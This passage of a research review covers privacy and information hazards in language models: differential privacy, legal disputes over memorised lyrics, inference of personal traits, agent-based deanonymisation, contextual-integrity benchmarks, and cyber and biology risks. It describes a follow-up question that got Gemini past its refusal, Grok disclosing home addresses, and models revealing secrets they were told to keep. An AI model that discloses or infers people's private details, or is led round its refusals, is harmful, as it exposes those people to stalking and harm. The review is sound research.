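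In 2021, Weidinger and her co-authors thought that this method, like redaction, might be impractical for web text. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues added that researchers had fine-tuned only small models this way, and that nobody had yet established whether it suited training from scratch on large web datasets.

Lukas and colleagues tested fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8. The share of names an attacker could extract from the court cases fell from 23% to about 3%. When the attacker instead had to pick the missing name in a sentence from 100 candidates, accuracy fell from 70% to 8%, still well above the 1% expected by chance. Only names that occurred more than once leaked from the protected models, because differential privacy protects each record separately. If "Jane Doe was diagnosed with cancer" is in the emails of ten colleagues, removing any one email changes little, and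 the model can still learn the fact.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google answered part of the question about training from scratch. They trained a one-billion-parameter model entirely with differential privacy and called it the largest open model trained this way. The training data was the 13-trillion-token collection of web pages, code and science articles used for an earlier Google model. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, so that shared patterns would outweigh the noise added for privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the team prompted VaultGemma with openings from about a million training samples, they detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

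The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If someone's details appear in k sequences, ε becomes kε in the worst case. The man whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had them on six web pages. Six sequences would raise ε from 2 to 12 and give a factor of about 163,000, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into one in six. The formal guarantee is therefore weak for people whose details recur across the web, although this figure is an upper bound and the actual risk is probably far lower.

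VaultGemma also performs much worse than an ordinary model. It scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, while Gemma 3 1B, Google's non-private model of the same size, scored 40%. On an easy science test, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 1B scored 71%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier.

Some of that loss is in factual accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% could be due to chance, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims at ε = 16. VaultGemma, still their example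 of a model privately trained from scratch, also made more factual errors than ordinary Gemma models.

Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the noise, which spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The models often generated false information when they had not learned a fact. A model that can't reproduce Alice Talbot's address might therefore output someone else's, which would protect her but harm whoever lives there.

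### Whether a model stores its training data

The 2021 report compared a leaking model to a "storage device", and courts and regulators now have to decide how literally to take such language. If a model contains personal data, European privacy law may apply to the model itself as well as its answers, and people might be able to demand that the developer erase their data.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and left regulators to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the risk that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through queries must be insignificant, considering the means people are reasonably likely to use.

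A German court went further in a copyright case that GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns and don't store specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the regional court in Munich*. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that on November 11, 2025, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The court considered it irrelevant that the parameters hold probability values instead of a plain copy. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, which fits the finding by Cooper and colleagues that accidental matches almost vanish at 50 tokens.

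OpenAI has appealed, and the case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The lower court has ruled the same way against Suno, which generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original, and that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

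Engineers on both sides could agree about what the models do and still disagree about the word "store". Sinha and colleagues report that Google's earlier models memorized training data, but deny in a footnote that a model "contains" that data in the sense of holding a copy. They say it memorizes "attributes" of the data that let it generate the text in certain cases.

The comparison with an MP3 file works well for lyrics that a model recites on request, but less well for most of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1, which left a measurable trace in the model but would not be extracted in 100,000 attempts. The Munich court relied on the lyrics being retrievable, and the Board's test depends on what someone could realistically extract. Under either approach, memorized text that is practically impossible to extract might not count as stored.

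## Inferring private facts and disclosing dangerous information since 2021

In 2021, Weidinger and her co-authors labeled two information hazards "anticipated". They expected models to infer private facts about people, and to leak or infer sensitive information such as a security flaw. Researchers have since observed the first hazard many times, using real people's posts and photos. Evidence for the second is fairly strong for software flaws and much weaker for biology.

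### Personal traits in ordinary comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a comment modeled on real Reddit posts, whose writer kept getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The model answered that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver.

For their main test, they sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the profiles and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to find. The labeling took about 112 hours. They then gave nine models the comments and asked for three guesses per attribute.

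GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably certain of, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that a model does this work at 1/100 of the cost of human labelers and in 1/240 of the time. They found that the models had memorized only a few common links and quotes from the comments, so the results are good evidence that the models inferred the answers.

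However, the 85.5% covers only facts that a careful human reader could find, in forums chosen because people were likely to reveal such things there. It is therefore not the chance that GPT-4 will guess a random person's age or income. Eight attributes for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, and the researchers could assign only about a quarter of these with reasonable certainty. The labels are also the researchers' own judgments, which no Reddit user confirmed.

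Photos can reveal private facts too. According to *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), most of the 13 models tested were better than non-expert humans at working out where a photo was taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which uses 525 ordinary photos, reports that models can still locate photos after the metadata and obvious identifiers are removed. The general look of a scene is often enough for a rough location, while a precise one depends more on small, distinctive details.

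### From traits to names

A model with a search engine can identify an anonymous writer, not just infer that she is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent to find the person on the web. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

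People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide, and the researchers say that their accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. A smaller, more realistic test used partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists. The researchers judge that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, though they could not fully verify this.

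Such an attack can also harm people by naming the wrong person, especially if most of the accounts it examines have no match to find. Lermen and colleagues study this with a second method, in which software compares an account with a fixed list of candidates. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match on the list. Then

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Precision is the share of the software's answers that are correct. TPR is the share of matchable accounts it identifies correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names anyone.

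Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the software could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision. This requires it to wrongly name only about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, but they measured that error rate on only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the software had made no errors on those, the true rate could still be 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of the names it gave would be correct. They present their broader conclusion, that the attack works when matches are very rare, as a conjecture, and their test was too small to confirm it.

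The newest models can sometimes identify a writer without searching the web. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine learning conference, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model named the author of 55% of the 15,000 reviews, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

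The model's accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in its training data. This complicates the 2021 report's sharp distinction between leaks and inferences. The reviews were not public, so the model had to infer who wrote them, but it could do so only because it had learned from the reviewers' other writing. Removing someone's published work from the training data might therefore protect them from this kind of inference, though it would do little against an agent that can search the web.

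### Laboratory accuracy and actual harm

An experiment from December 2026 avoids one weakness of the Reddit study by asking the people who were profiled. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, researchers had an AI agent compile dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 80% found at least one item shocking. For one volunteer, the agent correctly inferred from the dates of two relationships an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

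Of these readers, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them. The readers had volunteered to take part, and they were judging possible harm.

Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases involve simpler disclosures. Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that xAI's chatbot Grok gave out private people's addresses with very little prompting. According to Cluley (2025) in *Privacy concerns raised*, Grok produced ten correct current home addresses and seven outdated ones for 33 names. A monitor cited in OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies the disclosures as realized harm because they violated people's privacy, whatever anyone later did with the addresses.

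A chatbot that gives out an address on request is disclosing a private fact rather than inferring one. The evidence that models can infer private facts is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how often people have used such inferences to hurt someone. Stalkers and employers have little reason to report how they learned something, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare.

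### Refusals and anonymized text

The 2021 report proposed preventing models from making certain types of inference in particular applications. There was little sign of this in 2023, when Staab and colleagues asked models to profile Reddit users. Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals were for comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

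Refusals have since become more common, but they are easy to get around. A writer for EPIC, a US privacy organization, asked Google's Gemini for a person's home address. Gemini refused, but answered a follow-up question with advice on how to locate someone. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block their method, because each of its steps (summarizing text, searching, and ranking candidates) looks harmless.

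The 2021 proposal may still work for a narrow product. The maker of a recruitment tool can decide that the tool will never output an applicant's religion, and an auditor can check that it doesn't. But a recruiter can still paste the application into a general-purpose chatbot.

People can also try to protect themselves by removing identifying details from what they write. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that replaced names, places, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, although the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place. Results for the five attributes that the tool covered depended on how hard the fact had been for a human to work out:

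| Difficulty for human labelers | GPT-4's accuracy, original text | GPT-4's accuracy, anonymized text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool helped most where people had stated a fact outright. It helped less where the clue was a turn of phrase or a local habit. Level 4 was an exception. Labelers there often had to look up something like a local event, whose name the tool could remove. The level 5 figures match a drop from nine to eight correct answers out of 13, so that small drop may reflect a single answer.

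Better defenses change the clues that reveal a photo's location. *Not Where You Think* describes a method that picks a plausible false location and edits a few small details in the photo to point there. The edits made it much harder for several models to locate photos precisely, even when attackers adapted to the defense. The drawback is that people have to publish slightly false photos.

### When the setting decides what is private

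The 2021 report defined private information as information about an individual. Contextual integrity, a theory that judges a disclosure by the norms of its setting, implies that this definition is not enough. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with another doctor but not with an advertiser. The theory describes each flow of information by five features: whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

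Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, use this theory to criticize both technical remedies in the 2021 report. Redaction requires software to recognize private information, but most private information has no fixed format. Differential privacy protects separate records, but people repeat each other's secrets, so the same secret can appear in several records. Consent is limited for the same reason. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, Alice has no say over the use of Bob's messages.

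Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. This would prevent many leaks, but it would not help in the Melbourne example, because it is public knowledge that Melbourne drivers make hook turns and the private information comes from the prompt.

A model can also reveal information in its prompt to the wrong person without inferring anything. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* with ConfAIde, a four-level benchmark. At the first two levels, the model judges how sensitive a type of information is and whether a given use of it meets people's expectations. At the third, one character tells another a secret, and the listener later has a reason to share it with someone else. GPT-4 revealed the secret 22% of the time and ChatGPT 93%.

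At the fourth level, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party, and agree that the colleague must not know. The colleague then joins, and the model must write a summary for everyone and a list of tasks for the colleague. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although the researchers had told both models to protect privacy.

These two percentages come from only 20 meeting transcripts, which GPT-4 wrote. They are often quoted as the rate at which models reveal private information where people would not, but Mireshghallah and colleagues asked human raters about only the first three levels, not the fourth, where the script itself made clear what should stay secret. The result is still worrying, since a model that fails with explicit instructions seems unlikely to do better when it has to work out the norm. The failure has no obvious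 place in the 2021 taxonomy because it is neither a leak from training data nor an inference.

Weidinger later contributed to a project on this problem. She is the eighth of 13 authors of a study by Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, and its list of contributions credits her with helping to supervise the work and edit the text. The team built assistants that fill in web forms for invented people, using up to 51 types of personal information. Eight human raters judged which details each kind of form needed. The researchers defined

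leakage = (fields filled in that should stay blank) / (fields that should stay blank)

An assistant using Google's Gemini Ultra and told to censor itself had a leakage of 21%. Adding a second step, in which the model described each flow of information in terms of contextual integrity before deciding whether to share it, reduced leakage to 1%. The assistant also filled in 86% of the necessary fields correctly, up from 79%.

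Most of that improvement probably came from separating the decision to share information from the task of filling in the form. A plain supervisor that answered yes or no, with no theory in its instructions, had 3% leakage and filled in 82% of the necessary fields. With the smaller Gemini Pro, the plain supervisor leaked less than the one based on contextual integrity (1% against 4%), though it filled in fewer necessary fields. The raters' judgments left roughly a third of the cases uncertain, so even a perfect assistant would often have no agreed norm to follow. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues left the problem of deliberately deceptive websites to future work.

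Researchers have since trained models to follow such norms. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites a project that used a small artificial dataset to substantially reduce inappropriate disclosures without making the model worse at its tasks. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, warns against reading its leakage rates as estimates of harm to real users, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios.

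Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong privacy risks. They had GPT-4.1 classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 48.4% concerned leaks of training data, and 43.6% concerned the exposure of users' chats by companies or hackers. Only 5.8% concerned inferences about people, and 2.0% concerned disclosures by agents and similar systems.

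The imbalance is real, but the number of papers on a risk doesn't measure its danger, and the period covered begins years before language models could profile anyone from a few comments. Mireshghallah and Li also call the recitation of pre-training data an "overrated" threat. This seems too dismissive, given how cheaply Nasr and colleagues recovered such text from ChatGPT.

### Software flaws, biology and self-harm

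The 2021 report's hypothetical example of disclosing sensitive information was a model that pieced together NASA's biggest security vulnerability from scattered documents. The nearest real development is a model that analyzes software and works out how to attack it. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their software.

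In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The result supports a modified version of the 2021 prediction, because a model that can work out an attack from the code may produce information that nobody has written down, and that therefore can't be redacted from the training data.

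In biology, true information seems to help less on its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it doesn't show how much newer models would help novices or how much any model would help trained biologists. But it measured what people could do, unlike tests of a model's knowledge.

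The 2021 report's example of self-harm was a truthful answer to a question about suicide methods, and recent lawsuits concern a similar harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

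These are allegations, and only some concern information hazards. Failing to discourage someone does not disclose information, and the complaints that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice may involve false statements.

### Limited access and filtered training data

Limiting access to Mythos Preview had the drawback that the 2021 report had warned of, since it kept useful knowledge from defenders whom Anthropic didn't select. But the strictest limits didn't last long. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This keeps most of the model's knowledge available, but a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question, and a filter that checks only the question will sometimes make the wrong decision.

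Access limits also fail once a developer publishes a model's parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

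That result somewhat eases the worry about lost knowledge, as long as the filter is narrow. A vaccine researcher may need some of the same facts as an attacker, and a test of unrelated abilities would not show that those facts were missing. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. Filtering looks even less promising for software flaws, because attacking a program takes largely the same skill as understanding and repairing it.
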